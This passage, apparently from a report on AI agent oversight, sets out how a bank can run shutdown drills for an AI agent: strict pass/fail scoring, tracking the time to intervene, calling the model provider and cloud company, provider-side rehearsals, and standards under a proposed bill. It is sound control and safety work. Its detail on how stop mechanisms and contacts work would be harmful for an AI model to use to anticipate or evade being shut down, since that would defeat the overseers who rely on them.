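The bank should count the whole drill as failed if it fails any row, because an average score would hide that failure. For example, a team that stops the agent in 40 seconds but leaves a working refund key hasn't stopped the losses.

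Carlucci and colleagues recommend tracking the time between alert and intervention, along with other signs that controls are weakening. If the bank takes 6, 9 and then 14 minutes to reach a decision in three successive drills, it passes each time but will probably fail soon. A single pass is also weak evidence, because even ten in a row are compatible with a true failure rate of about 25%.

The drill should include the other companies. The bank can simulate losing the model by blocking it on the bank's own network, then phone the emergency contacts at the provider and the cloud company. The bank passes this part only if it reaches somebody who could suspend an account, rather than a recorded message or a sales representative.

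Rehearsing a shutdown is harder for a provider, because turning off a shared model harms real customers. The provider could withdraw the model for ten minutes, at an agreed time, from customers who volunteer. According to CalMatters, California's report recommends that large developers demonstrate they can shut down their models in an emergency. A demonstration on a spare copy would show that the developer can stop the model, but not whether customers such as hospitals could manage without it.

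Common standards would also help customers compare providers. The Stop Rogue AI Act, a bipartisan bill from September, would have the US National Institute of Standards and Technology develop standards for controlling agents (McEachran, 2026, *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*). These could include a standard drill.

Drills also give the bank better figures for the stopping rule. If two people each spend ten hours cleaning up, at $100 an hour, that part of the one-off cost is $2,000. The bank can then tell the night team how likely a real problem must be to justify a stop, which is easier to use at 2 am than a formula.

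Some drills should turn out to be false alarms. Carlucci and colleagues warn that a mistaken stop can damage trust and make people less willing to order or obey the next one. If the evidence at the time was above the threshold, the clerk who stopped the agent made the right decision, and a manager should say so the next morning.
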